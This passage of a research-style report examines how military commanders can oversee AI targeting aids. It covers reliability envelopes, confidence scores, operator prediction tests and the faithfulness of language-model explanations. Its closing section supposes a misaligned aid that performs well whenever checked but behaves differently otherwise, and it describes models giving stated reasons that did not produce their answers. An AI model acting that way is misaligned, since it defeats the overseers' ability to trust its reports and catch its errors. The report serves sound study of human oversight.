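| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to let wrong advice change their answer, but they were also much better at the task. The public's practice score of 52% was close to chance, since there were only two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference in how often wrong advice changed people's answers remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

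They suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain the difference. Their analysis only partly supports this, because once they accounted for which group people belonged to, knowing more about AI didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice. Cadets also differ from the public in having chosen a military career, and they took the survey three years later, when AI tools were far more common.

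Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their reluctance. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the 524 or so easier rounds in which the design would have given them any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Because the paper counts advice as followed only when someone switches answers, it would count that cadet as rejecting the advice, even though she had no reason to switch.

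Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between that adviser and the other one. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but it couldn't help them catch errors. The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A commander who knows only that her decision aid has passed its tests would be in the same position if the tests had been poor.

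### Serving personnel and targeting decisions

The study closest to the warehouse decision is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. The researchers built a replica of a real military targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explainable features reduced the aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

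Less aversion to advice is an improvement only if the advice is right, and the reported findings don't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept right advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The Israeli result could reflect the same pattern or a real improvement in judgement. Some of the original reluctance may have been sound, since an officer should want better evidence when more civilians are at risk.

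People may also pay little attention to an aid's advice, in which case explaining the advice can't help them. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes experiments in 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. The research concerned software that detects, tracks and labels things on a screen, and it started from the premise that little evidence supported the common assumption that such labels reduce error. In a related article from the Centre, researchers argue that both optimists and pessimists may be wrong to assume that soldiers will give much consideration to the output of decision aids.

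### What officers say they want

Military officials often ask for explanations. In 2022 Thomas Kenney, then chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, said it was "absolutely essential" that an algorithm explain its decisions to its users, according to C4ISRNET. DARPA's programme worked from a list of questions that a user might ask. The list, which appears in the programme briefing *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), includes "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The last two concern the reliability envelope, and a perfect explanation of a particular nomination might answer neither.

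Surveys of officers deal mostly with trust. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments. Officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control, and when there was international oversight. Lushenko cites similar findings from a study of senior British officers.

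These answers could help a force design an aid that officers will use, but they don't show which aid would help officers catch mistakes. At West Point, attitudes to AI didn't significantly predict who followed wrong advice. In the Amidar experiment, people rated the explanations highly but still couldn't predict the program's behavior much better. An officer may still have good reason to want an explanation, since she may have to justify the strike to her superiors. But a force would need a different kind of test to find out whether the explanation improves her decisions.

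### Training, time pressure and rank

Military training may make people better at rejecting wrong advice. The cadets' results suggest this, as does the Oregon work, in which an Army procedure helped people with no military background. But a force can also train people to trust a machine too much. Kahn and colleagues warn that if standing procedures have staff rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from senior officers' choices rather than an individual's bias.

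The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. Every main round of the aircraft task had a time limit, so the results don't show how the cadets would have done without one. Pressure may not always make people defer to a system. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output. A shortage of time might reduce the value of explanations more than that of other kinds of help, because explanations take time to read and the aircraft task already left only seconds to look at a wing.

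Lushenko found only limited differences in trust between ranks, but his sample consisted of senior officers. Kahn and colleagues note that mid-career, late-career and non-commissioned officers still need testing. Experience might help a brigade commander notice that a nomination makes no sense, but she sees more summaries and less raw evidence than a junior analyst does. Lushenko also observes that leaders set norms for how their subordinates adopt technology, so an intelligence officer who knows that his commander trusts the aid may be slower to mention the bakery. Experiments on people working alone can't detect this effect.

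A force could run much of the missing experiment on its own records. Suppose 60 officers each judged 40 old nominations near towns, including 12 that investigators had since confirmed were wrong. If half the officers saw explanations, each group would make 360 judgments of wrong nominations. If officers caught about half of the errors, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly seven percentage points, or somewhat more because each officer's answers tend to be similar. The experiment could therefore detect a large benefit or harm from explanations. Finding 40 buildings whose contents someone had checked would probably be harder than finding 60 officers.

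## Knowing where a system fails instead of how it reasons

A force that finds out what was in the buildings its decision aid nominated can also tell commanders where the aid tends to be wrong. Knowing where the aid is and isn't reliable is the main alternative to understanding how it reasoned in each case.

### How an overall figure misleads

Suppose a force tests a decision aid on 1,000 old nominations. The aid is right 98% of the time in familiar terrain, which accounts for 90% of the nominations, and 68% of the time elsewhere.

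| | Nominations | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar terrain | 900 | 882 | 18 | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 100 | 68 | 32 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

A commander who knows only that the aid is 95% accurate overall would expect about five wrong nominations among the 100 in unfamiliar terrain. There are actually 32, nearly two-thirds of all the aid's errors.

Knowing the envelope could change her decision. Suppose she thinks a wrong strike is five times as bad as missing a real target. She should then approve a strike only if the label has more than a five in six chance (about 83%) of being right. She would approve nominations everywhere if she relied on the overall figure, but if she knew the envelope, she would reject those in unfamiliar terrain or look for more evidence.

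The envelope also helps her staff decide what to check. Suppose they have time to check 100 of the 1,000 nominations and catch three-quarters of the errors in those they check. They will catch about four of the 50 errors if they choose at random, and 24 if they check only nominations from unfamiliar terrain.

### Learning the weak spots from experience

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an AI's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. To test how well people learn this boundary, the researchers had them play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the correct one. They gained four cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. The researchers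 defined defects at random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

Players generally improved with practice, but slowly. In one version, Marvin failed on all small circles. One player learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Players did worse when Marvin's errors took longer to describe or when the objects had more features.

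Players struggled most when errors were partly random. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of one group of objects and 15% of the rest, only about half the players made the best choice in a typical round, and they hardly improved. These results also somewhat overstate how well players did, because the researchers excluded the bottom quarter of performers. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared patterns of AI error.

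A commander would probably find her aid's weak spots harder to learn. Even in unfamiliar terrain, it is right about two times in three, so most of her experience there would encourage her to trust it. Players also found out after every round whether Marvin had been right, whereas she may never learn what was in the building. Someone else therefore needs to count the aid's errors and tell her.

### Showing the system's confidence

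Experimenters have tried showing people a system's confidence in each case and teaching them its weak spots beforehand. Both have sometimes improved people's decisions, but neither has reliably helped people detect the system's errors.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and a model's. Some were shown the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, for example eight times out of ten. These participants chose the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently less often when it was below 60%. Participants who didn't see the confidence relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

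But seeing the model's confidence did not make participants' final answers more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Even when they had good reason to doubt its answer, their own was less likely to be right.

A commander might benefit more from the same doubt than the participants. Participants had to choose one of two answers, so rejecting the model's answer meant choosing the other. A commander who doubts a label can hold fire or redirect a drone.

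In a second experiment, participants saw how much each fact about a person had contributed to the model's prediction. These explanations didn't help them decide when to rely on the model and didn't improve accuracy. But only nine people saw the explanations, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Results from 2025 are mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence led people to follow its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong, though they still tended to follow wrong advice. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that when an AI showed low confidence in a breast-cancer diagnosis, users agreed with it less and took longer, but performed slightly worse.

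A low confidence score can identify doubtful cases without helping people resolve them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 problems on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing its two most likely answers made people 17.4 percentage points more accurate on the problems it had got right, but only 5.3 points more accurate on those it had got wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant.

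A misleading confidence score can lead people to rely on an AI when it is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only about 26% of participants noticed that an AI was overconfident. The rate of such misuse was 41%, compared with 28% when the AI's confidence was accurate. A commander needs to know whether a score of 0.91 is accurate in the terrain in front of her, and she can't learn that from the score itself. She should be especially wary when a language model's writing sounds certain. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists such models' inability to give reliable estimates of uncertainty among the causes of overreliance.

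### Teaching people when to rely on the system

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) simulated an AI that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. It was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people practised on nine examples and wrote down a lesson from each. They then faced 15 new questions, and either answered each one themselves or handed it to the AI without seeing its answer.

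Only 25 of the 50 drew the right lessons. Some generalised too far, for example by writing that the AI was good at "people" when the relevant group was musicians.

The results don't show better error detection. The researchers scored answers out of 100 by how closely their wording matched the correct answer. Taught participants scored 67.6 when they answered for themselves, compared with 57.6 for an untaught group. But on questions they handed to the AI, they scored 50.7, compared with 57.8 for the untaught group, because they more often deferred to the AI when it was wrong. Overall, the groups scored about the same. The untaught group had an advantage, however, because it could see the AI's answers before deciding whether to use them.

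*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a real AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs. All participants first received a card with the AI's accuracy in different conditions, which amounts to a small reliability envelope. People who had only the card were right 77.2% of the time with the AI's help, slightly less than the AI alone (79.0%) or people alone (78.5%). Those who also practised on examples of where to trust or ignore the AI reached 82.6%. Similar training made no difference on general-knowledge and academic questions. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether people caught more of the AI's errors.

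The card also shows how an envelope can be accurate but useless. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights and 62% for images with one to four. A person checking whether an image contains a traffic light can't use those figures, because she would need to know the answer first. Similarly, knowing how often the aid mislabels bakeries wouldn't help a commander unless she already suspected that the building was one. The conditions in an envelope must be recognisable before she decides, such as terrain, weather or time of day.

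*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that telling people how an AI performed on particular groups of cases improved their accuracy on two of three tasks. It did not improve their accuracy at classifying satellite images, probably the task closest to a commander's work. People were inconsistent in overruling the AI where it was known to fail, and some of the improvement came from relying on it more where they had received no warning.

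*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) is more encouraging. When the researchers cut an AI's accuracy from 100% to 60%, people who had information about the surrounding conditions were better at judging when to agree with it.

General warnings may help less than knowing where a system fails. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a medical education study in which a warning reduced people's trust in AI as a source but did not reduce the influence of its particular false statements.

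Knowing how a system works doesn't guarantee better error detection either. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Participants who were first taught how the assistant was structured understood it better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

### How testing produces an envelope

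To learn the conditions in which a decision aid is reliable, a force needs test cases where it knows the truth, such as buildings its troops have since entered. It sorts these cases by conditions an officer could recognise before using the aid, runs the aid on them, and counts the errors in each group. CSET recommends testing decision aids under different operational conditions and telling users where they perform well and badly. It also reports that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated.

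One problem is too few tests. If a force tests the aid from the opening example on 100 typical nominations, only about ten will come from unfamiliar terrain. An aid that is right 68% of the time there would still get nine or ten of the ten right about one time in eight. The force should therefore include rare conditions in its tests more often than they occur in use. Even with 200 cases from unfamiliar terrain, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

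The number of cases needed grows quickly as the force adds conditions. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, day and night, two sensors and five types of building make 180 combinations. Twenty cases of each would require 3,600 buildings whose contents somebody had checked.

A force can combine groups to get more cases, but then it has to decide which past cases count as similar. The warehouse commander's aid was right in 28 of 40 cases near towns. Suppose six of those cases used night footage, and the aid was right in three of them. Those six are more like tonight's case, but they are weak evidence that the aid is worse at night, because an aid that is right 70% of the time would get three or fewer of six right about one time in four. There is no formula for choosing which group she should use. An engineer who knows that the camera loses detail in the dark would have good reason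 to give the six cases more weight.

### How an envelope goes out of date

Some changes affect only the aid's overall accuracy. If the front moves and half the nominations come from unfamiliar terrain, overall accuracy falls from 95% to 83%, but accuracy is still 98% on familiar terrain and 68% on unfamiliar terrain. A commander who knows these two figures can keep using them.

Other changes also make the separate figures wrong. CSET points out that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. In war, a new type of lorry or a wave of refugees sheltering in warehouses could make a decision aid fail in the same way, and its operators might not notice.

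An enemy can cause such changes on purpose. Suppose the aid makes 100 nominations in familiar terrain and 98 are right. If the enemy then sets out 50 dummy launchers and the aid nominates 40 of them, 98 of 140 nominations are right, or 70%, although neither the terrain nor the software has changed. An enemy who learns where the aid does badly can also move its real weapons there.

A software update can change where the aid fails. Suppose the staff use their 100 checks on unfamiliar terrain, catching 24 of the aid's 50 errors and missing 26. The vendor then supplies a version that makes only 40 errors in 1,000 nominations. Twenty-eight of them are among 100 nominations made at night in familiar terrain, and only four are in unfamiliar terrain. If the staff keep checking unfamiliar terrain, they will catch three errors and miss 37. The new version is more accurate, but it leads to 11 more wrong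 strikes. If the staff knew about the change and checked the night-time nominations instead, they would miss only 19 errors.

Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier experiments, in which more accurate updates could make people and AI do worse together for this reason. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) therefore calls for updates that stay compatible with users' expectations. A force that can't get such updates should at least retest the aid and tell commanders what has changed.

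The conditions under which an aid is reliable can also depend on who uses it. CSET gives the example of software that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. A senior commander might lack the background knowledge to spot its mistakes, so results from tests with intelligence officers wouldn't apply to her. Relying on tests also means assuming that the aid will behave the same way in use, which may not be true of a misaligned system.

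CSET recommends certifying units regularly and having commanders authorise an aid only for particular times, places and contexts. It compares this to the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, which can fire by itself, though crews allow this only under strict conditions. A decision aid's software could enforce such limits by flagging any nomination outside the tested conditions, so a tired officer wouldn't have to remember them.

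### The outdated map

Suppose another nomination on the commander's list is a yard in familiar terrain, which the aid labels a military vehicle depot. It based the label on footage of lorries parked in rows and a six-year-old map that marks the site as army property. The army has since sold the yard to a haulage firm.

A commander who knows only how reliable the aid is in different conditions would trust the label, because the aid is right 98% of the time in this terrain. If she could see the evidence, she might notice the date on the map and ask who owns the yard now.

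The 98% figure can be correct and still mislead her. Suppose the aid mislabels 20 of every 1,000 nominations in familiar terrain, so it is right 98% of the time. Ten of the 1,000 rely on an outdated map, and five of those ten are among the errors. Once she knows that this nomination relies on an outdated map, the chance that its label is right falls to 50%.

Understanding the case can also mislead the commander. Suppose the aid nominates a building in unfamiliar terrain, based on a current map, clear footage and several intercepted calls. She can follow exactly why it chose the building, and she finds the evidence convincing. But the aid has been wrong in 32 of 100 such cases, and the evidence may have looked just as good in many of those. She can't learn from one building how often this kind of evidence is misleading.

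| Nomination | If she knows only the envelope | If she sees only the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar terrain, outdated map | Probably approves | May notice the map's date |
| Unfamiliar terrain, convincing evidence | Looks for another source | Probably approves |
| Familiar terrain, good decoy | Probably approves | Probably approves |

A commander with ten minutes can check the envelope in seconds, while examining the evidence may take most of her time, so it makes sense to use the envelope to decide which nominations to examine closely. But the yard is in familiar terrain, where the envelope gives her the least reason to look. The force could reduce this problem by showing the map's date beside every nomination. After tracing several errors to old maps, it could add the map's age to the conditions in the envelope. Until then, it would depend on somebody noticing the date.

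## Testing understanding by asking operators to predict the system

A commander who has the aid's error rates and the evidence for each nomination may still misunderstand how the aid behaves. A prediction test checks her understanding by having her say what the aid will output before she sees it. This is more direct than asking her whether she understands the aid, and people are poor judges of their own understanding.

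### Why a sense of understanding is weak evidence

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips, and people lowered their ratings after trying to explain in detail how these things work. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge themselves much more accurately on facts and procedures. So a commander can probably tell whether she knows how to call up the drone footage, but not whether she knows why lorries in the footage move a building up the list.

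Explanations of AI can produce the same illusion. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which explanations made users feel that they understood a system, but the users were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that asking people to apply their understanding made them consistently rate it lower.

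Self-ratings have some value. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's sense of how easy an explanation was matched how well they had grasped what it stated. Self-ratings are less useful for what an explanation leaves out. If the aid's reasons mention lorries and a warm roof, a commander can tell whether she followed them. But she may assume that the hour of the deliveries mattered too, though the aid didn't mention it.

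*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which the US Air Force's research laboratory sponsored, proposes measuring users' satisfaction and understanding separately. Its satisfaction scale records how well users feel they understand a system, while other methods measure their mental model, or working idea of how the system behaves. Eight volunteers who tried the scale tended to rate good explanations above deliberately bad ones, though the difference was not quite significant. The bad explanations were sparse and partly false. A fluent explanation that misdescribed the system would have been a harder test of the scale, and a language model is more likely to write that kind.

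### Three things to predict

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two kinds of prediction test, but a commander also needs a third.

- Forward simulation: given the input, she says what the system will output. An officer watches footage of an unlabelled building and says whether the aid will call it a munitions store.
- Counterfactual simulation: given an input and its output, she says how the output will change if the input does. The aid has labelled the warehouse a munitions store, and she says what it would have done if the same lorries had come at noon.
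- Error prediction: she says whether the system will be right or wrong about a case.

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test, people had to say what they would change to get a particular output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people a changed input and asked them to predict the output, because this is easier to do with many people and cases.

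An officer can pass the first two tests without knowing whether the output is true. She may correctly predict that the aid will label a bakery a munitions store and also believe the label. To predict errors, she must know something about buildings as well as about the aid. Hoffman and colleagues list questions that users ask, including one that corresponds to each test: "What will it do next?", "What would it have done if x were different?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?"

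### Scoring the answers

Suppose a system recommends "strike" in 30 of 40 test cases. Someone who always guesses "strike" will be right 75% of the time without knowing anything else about the system. An operator who predicts 34 of the 40 correctly, or 85%, has got four of the ten cases that this guess would miss. A chance-corrected score expresses her result as a share of the possible improvement:

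(0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.4

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always guessing "strike", and a negative score means worse than that. But forty cases is a small sample, and an operator whose long-run accuracy was only 75% would get 34 or more right about one time in ten.

A good overall score can also hide complete ignorance of the system's mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong in four of the 40 cases. One officer is an excellent judge of targets but has never used the system, so she works out the right answer each time and assumes the system will reach it too. A second officer has learned the system's habits.

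| | All cases (40) | Chance-corrected score | System right (36) | System wrong (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows targets, not the system | 36 | 0.6 | 36 | 0 |
| Knows the system's habits | 34 | 0.4 | 31 | 3 |

The officer who has never used the system scores higher, but every error the system makes would surprise her. A test therefore needs a separate score for the cases the system gets wrong, and four such cases are too few to show much. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) recommend including more errors than the system makes in normal use.

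Hase and Bansal balanced their cases so that, for each of its two possible outputs, the system was right half the time and wrong half the time. Someone who always guesses the same output then scores 50%, and so does someone who always gives the true answer. But a person who knows that half the cases are errors will be more suspicious than she would be in normal use, so her score doesn't predict how well she will do there.

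Testers should report both the share of the aid's errors that an officer foresaw and the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly doubted. Her overall accuracy could mislead, because the aid is right in 97.5% of open-country cases and she could match that figure by always predicting "right", without foreseeing any errors. The share of errors foreseen could also mislead by itself, because she could foresee every error by always predicting "wrong". Foreseeing 15 of 20 errors while doubting five of 20 correct outputs is better evidence of understanding than foreseeing 18 errors while doubting 16 correct outputs.

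Aids that use language models are also harder to predict, because the models can give different outputs for the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a single run as definitive when they test a model's explanations. If an aid recommends a strike in seven runs out of ten on identical evidence, nobody can expect to predict single runs with more than 70% accuracy. Testers should run each case several times and ask operators to predict how often the aid will recommend a strike.

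### Which explanations help people predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted what one program would conclude about film reviews, and what another would conclude about people's incomes. They first made predictions after seeing examples without explanations, then made them again with explanations, which came in five kinds:

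- a list of the words or facts that counted most, with a weight for each
- a rule that was enough to produce the output
- a series of small edits that would reverse the output
- a similar case that the program used for comparison
- a combination of all four

The weighted list improved predictions about incomes by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71% without explanations. The similar case improved counterfactual predictions by nearly ten points, from an average of 63%. No other improvement was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons, so about one might have been significant by chance. The margins of error were also wide enough that the study could have missed moderate benefits.

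The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output. The combination was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly improve prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they had rated an explanation more highly.

One of the failures shows how an explanation can be accurate and still not help with a counterfactual. A program had rated a review positive, and according to the rule, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that rating. The changed review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and differed in two other ways. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave students who relied on it no basis for predicting the new rating. Similarly, a commander who learns that night deliveries were enough to produce the label "munitions store" still doesn't know what the label would have been without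 them.

Researchers have since studied the explanations language models give for their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that it would say the same of pork belly, but when asked, it said pork belly was not hard to find there. Across many yes-or-no questions, the answers people inferred from the explanations of GPT-4 and an older model matched the models' actual answers about 80% of the time.

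That figure covers only the questions that people thought the explanation settled, a little over half of those the researchers generated. Chen and colleagues also had no comparison group without explanations, so we can't tell from the figure how much the explanations helped. They also found that explanations people considered more plausible were no better for predicting the model, which is more useful for a headquarters to know.

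*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared predictions made with and without explanations. Twenty-eight volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to an altered version. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. When the altered question reversed an assumption in the original, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

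Some explanations helped because they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the new question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth report that in some such cases, people abandoned a correct prediction after reading the explanation.

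### When language models do the predicting

Human tests are slow and expensive, so many newer studies use language models as the predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. They used a formula like the one that gave the operator's 0.4, but their baseline was the predictors' accuracy without explanations instead of the 75% from guessing. The explanations raised accuracy by roughly four to eleven percentage points, which was between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement.

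Mayne and colleagues also found that 5% to 15% of explanations were followed by a wrong prediction from all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let four men die by doing nothing or cause the deaths of four women by acting. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to act, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would again do nothing.

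The later paper *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports less favourable results. Explanations from two models did not help five predictor models. After further training, the two models' explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the kinds of task were different.

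Poché and colleagues found that predictor models often did well without any examples or explanations, apparently by solving the task themselves and giving their own answer as the prediction, as the officer who knows targets does in the table. This is a reason for caution about the whole approach. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model predict an aid may not help an officer.

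### What a prediction test can miss

An officer may predict an aid's outputs without understanding the aid. If she has noticed that it nominates every building with night deliveries, she will predict well until a building such as a fire station breaks the pattern. *How to Answer Why* (2020) objects that a count of correct predictions doesn't show which part of a person's mental model is wrong. Asking people to explain their predictions in writing can help locate the error. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants predicted whether an AI would classify eight examples as forged or authentic, rated their confidence and justified each answer. The objection is also weaker against counterfactual tests that use unfamiliar changes, because an officer who can say what would have altered many different outputs has much of what case-level understanding requires.

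An officer may also understand an aid without being able to predict it. If the aid nominates buildings that score above 0.90, an officer who knows exactly how it treats lorries and roofs may still be unable to tell whether a building will score 0.89 or 0.91. A fair test should avoid borderline cases or accept a probability as an answer. Failing such a test would show that she can't use her knowledge to anticipate the aid, and that inability matters more in a commander than in an engineer.

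A more serious problem is that an aid may be useful because its user can't predict it. A commander who always knew what it would recommend would hardly need it. People who couldn't foresee AlphaGo's moves could still reasonably expect it to win most of its games. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem and validated the system well enough in real use. Target nomination currently meets neither condition.

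Unpredictable outputs weaken the case for forward simulation more than the case for error prediction. A commander doesn't need to predict which of 10,000 buildings the aid will pick, but she should know that it often mistakes bakeries for munitions stores. Even error prediction may be impossible when the aid produces an original campaign plan, because nobody can establish afterwards whether the plan was right.

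Officers may also learn to pass the test without learning how the aid behaves. If a unit reuses the same 40 cases, its officers will soon know the answers, and they have good reason to memorise them if promotion depends on the result. Testers should come from outside the unit and use new cases each time.

### A test for a headquarters

A force could test an officer in about two hours. For the first part, the testers choose 40 buildings whose contents someone has since checked. The aid was right about 20 and wrong about 20, and it had labelled half of each group munitions stores. For each building, the officer sees the evidence but not the aid's label. She writes down what label the aid will give, whether it will be right, how confident she is and why.

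Having an operator write down the reason for her prediction makes it harder for her to excuse a bad one afterwards. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA's explainable AI programme, describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to preserve an oversimplified understanding.

For the second part, she sees 40 other buildings with the aid's labels and predicts each label after a change in the evidence. The label should change in half of these cases. These cases are much easier to collect because the testers only need to know what the aid will do, not what was in the buildings. Where possible, the testers should use pairs of real buildings that differ in one or two respects, as Mayne and colleagues did with patients and employees, because edited evidence may be unlike anything the aid would be given in use.

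Suppose the pass mark for predicting labels in the first part is at least 15 correct out of 20 cases where the aid was right, and at least 15 out of 20 where it was wrong. Someone guessing at random would almost never pass. An officer whose true accuracy is 85% in both groups would pass nearly nine times in ten, but one whose true accuracy is 75% would pass only about four times in ten. The force should decide beforehand which of these officers it wants to pass. It would also need to set pass marks for error prediction and for the second part.

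The ten munitions stores that the aid missed would be the hardest cases to find, because a force learns about them only if its troops search buildings that the aid didn't nominate.

Passing the test would show that this officer can anticipate this version of the aid in the tested conditions. Her force could then reasonably let her screen such nominations without an engineer beside her, and treat her doubts as grounds for delaying a strike. The force should not let her approve a strike merely because the aid nominated the target, because an officer might perfectly predict what the aid will do near towns, where it is often wrong. The test also doesn't measure her ability to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable.

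A good score may not mean that an officer will catch more errors in use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test such practical benefits, and in the experiment with New York flats, people who could see the model's formula were better at predicting the model but worse at catching its errors. A force should therefore compare officers' test scores with how many wrong nominations they catch over the following months. If the vendor replaces the model, officers should retake the test rather than rely on their old results.

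## Whether stated reasons and good records can be trusted in a possibly misaligned system

A commander who relies on her AI aid's error rates assumes that it will behave as it did in the cases people checked. If she relies on its stated reasons, she assumes that they influenced the label it gave. But a language model can give reasons that played no part in its answer, and a misaligned system, which pursues aims other than those its users intend, could perform well in every case that anyone checks but behave differently in others.

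### How a plausible reason can be the wrong one

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the output. Suppose a language model reads the whole file on the warehouse, labels the building a munitions store, and cites the lorries, the radio calls and the warm roof as evidence. The file also contains an analyst's two-year-old note reading "possible ammunition site, unconfirmed". An engineer deletes the note and runs the model again, and the label changes to "food depot". Everything in the model's explanation was true, but the label had depended on the note, which the explanation didn't mention.

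This can happen because language models produce a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each to fit the text so far. If the label comes first, the model then writes the kind of paragraph that usually follows such a label in the reports it learned from. Nothing requires it to work out which parts of the file affected the label. If a separate classifier supplied the label, the language model may have no access to the calculation it is supposed to explain.

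Developers often have models write out their reasoning before answering. This is called a chain of thought, and developers train "reasoning models" to produce long ones. The chain of thought can affect the answer because the model computes the answer from a text that includes it. But that text also includes the analyst's note, which can affect the answer directly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which models had settled on an answer before they wrote their reasoning.

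Even if the paragraph is unfaithful, the lorries are still there, and the commander can judge for herself what they show. But she won't know what the label depends on. She might ask the analyst who wrote the note for a second opinion and count his agreement as independent support. She would also be wrong about which other buildings the aid is likely to mislabel.

### Measurements of faithfulness

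Researchers test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

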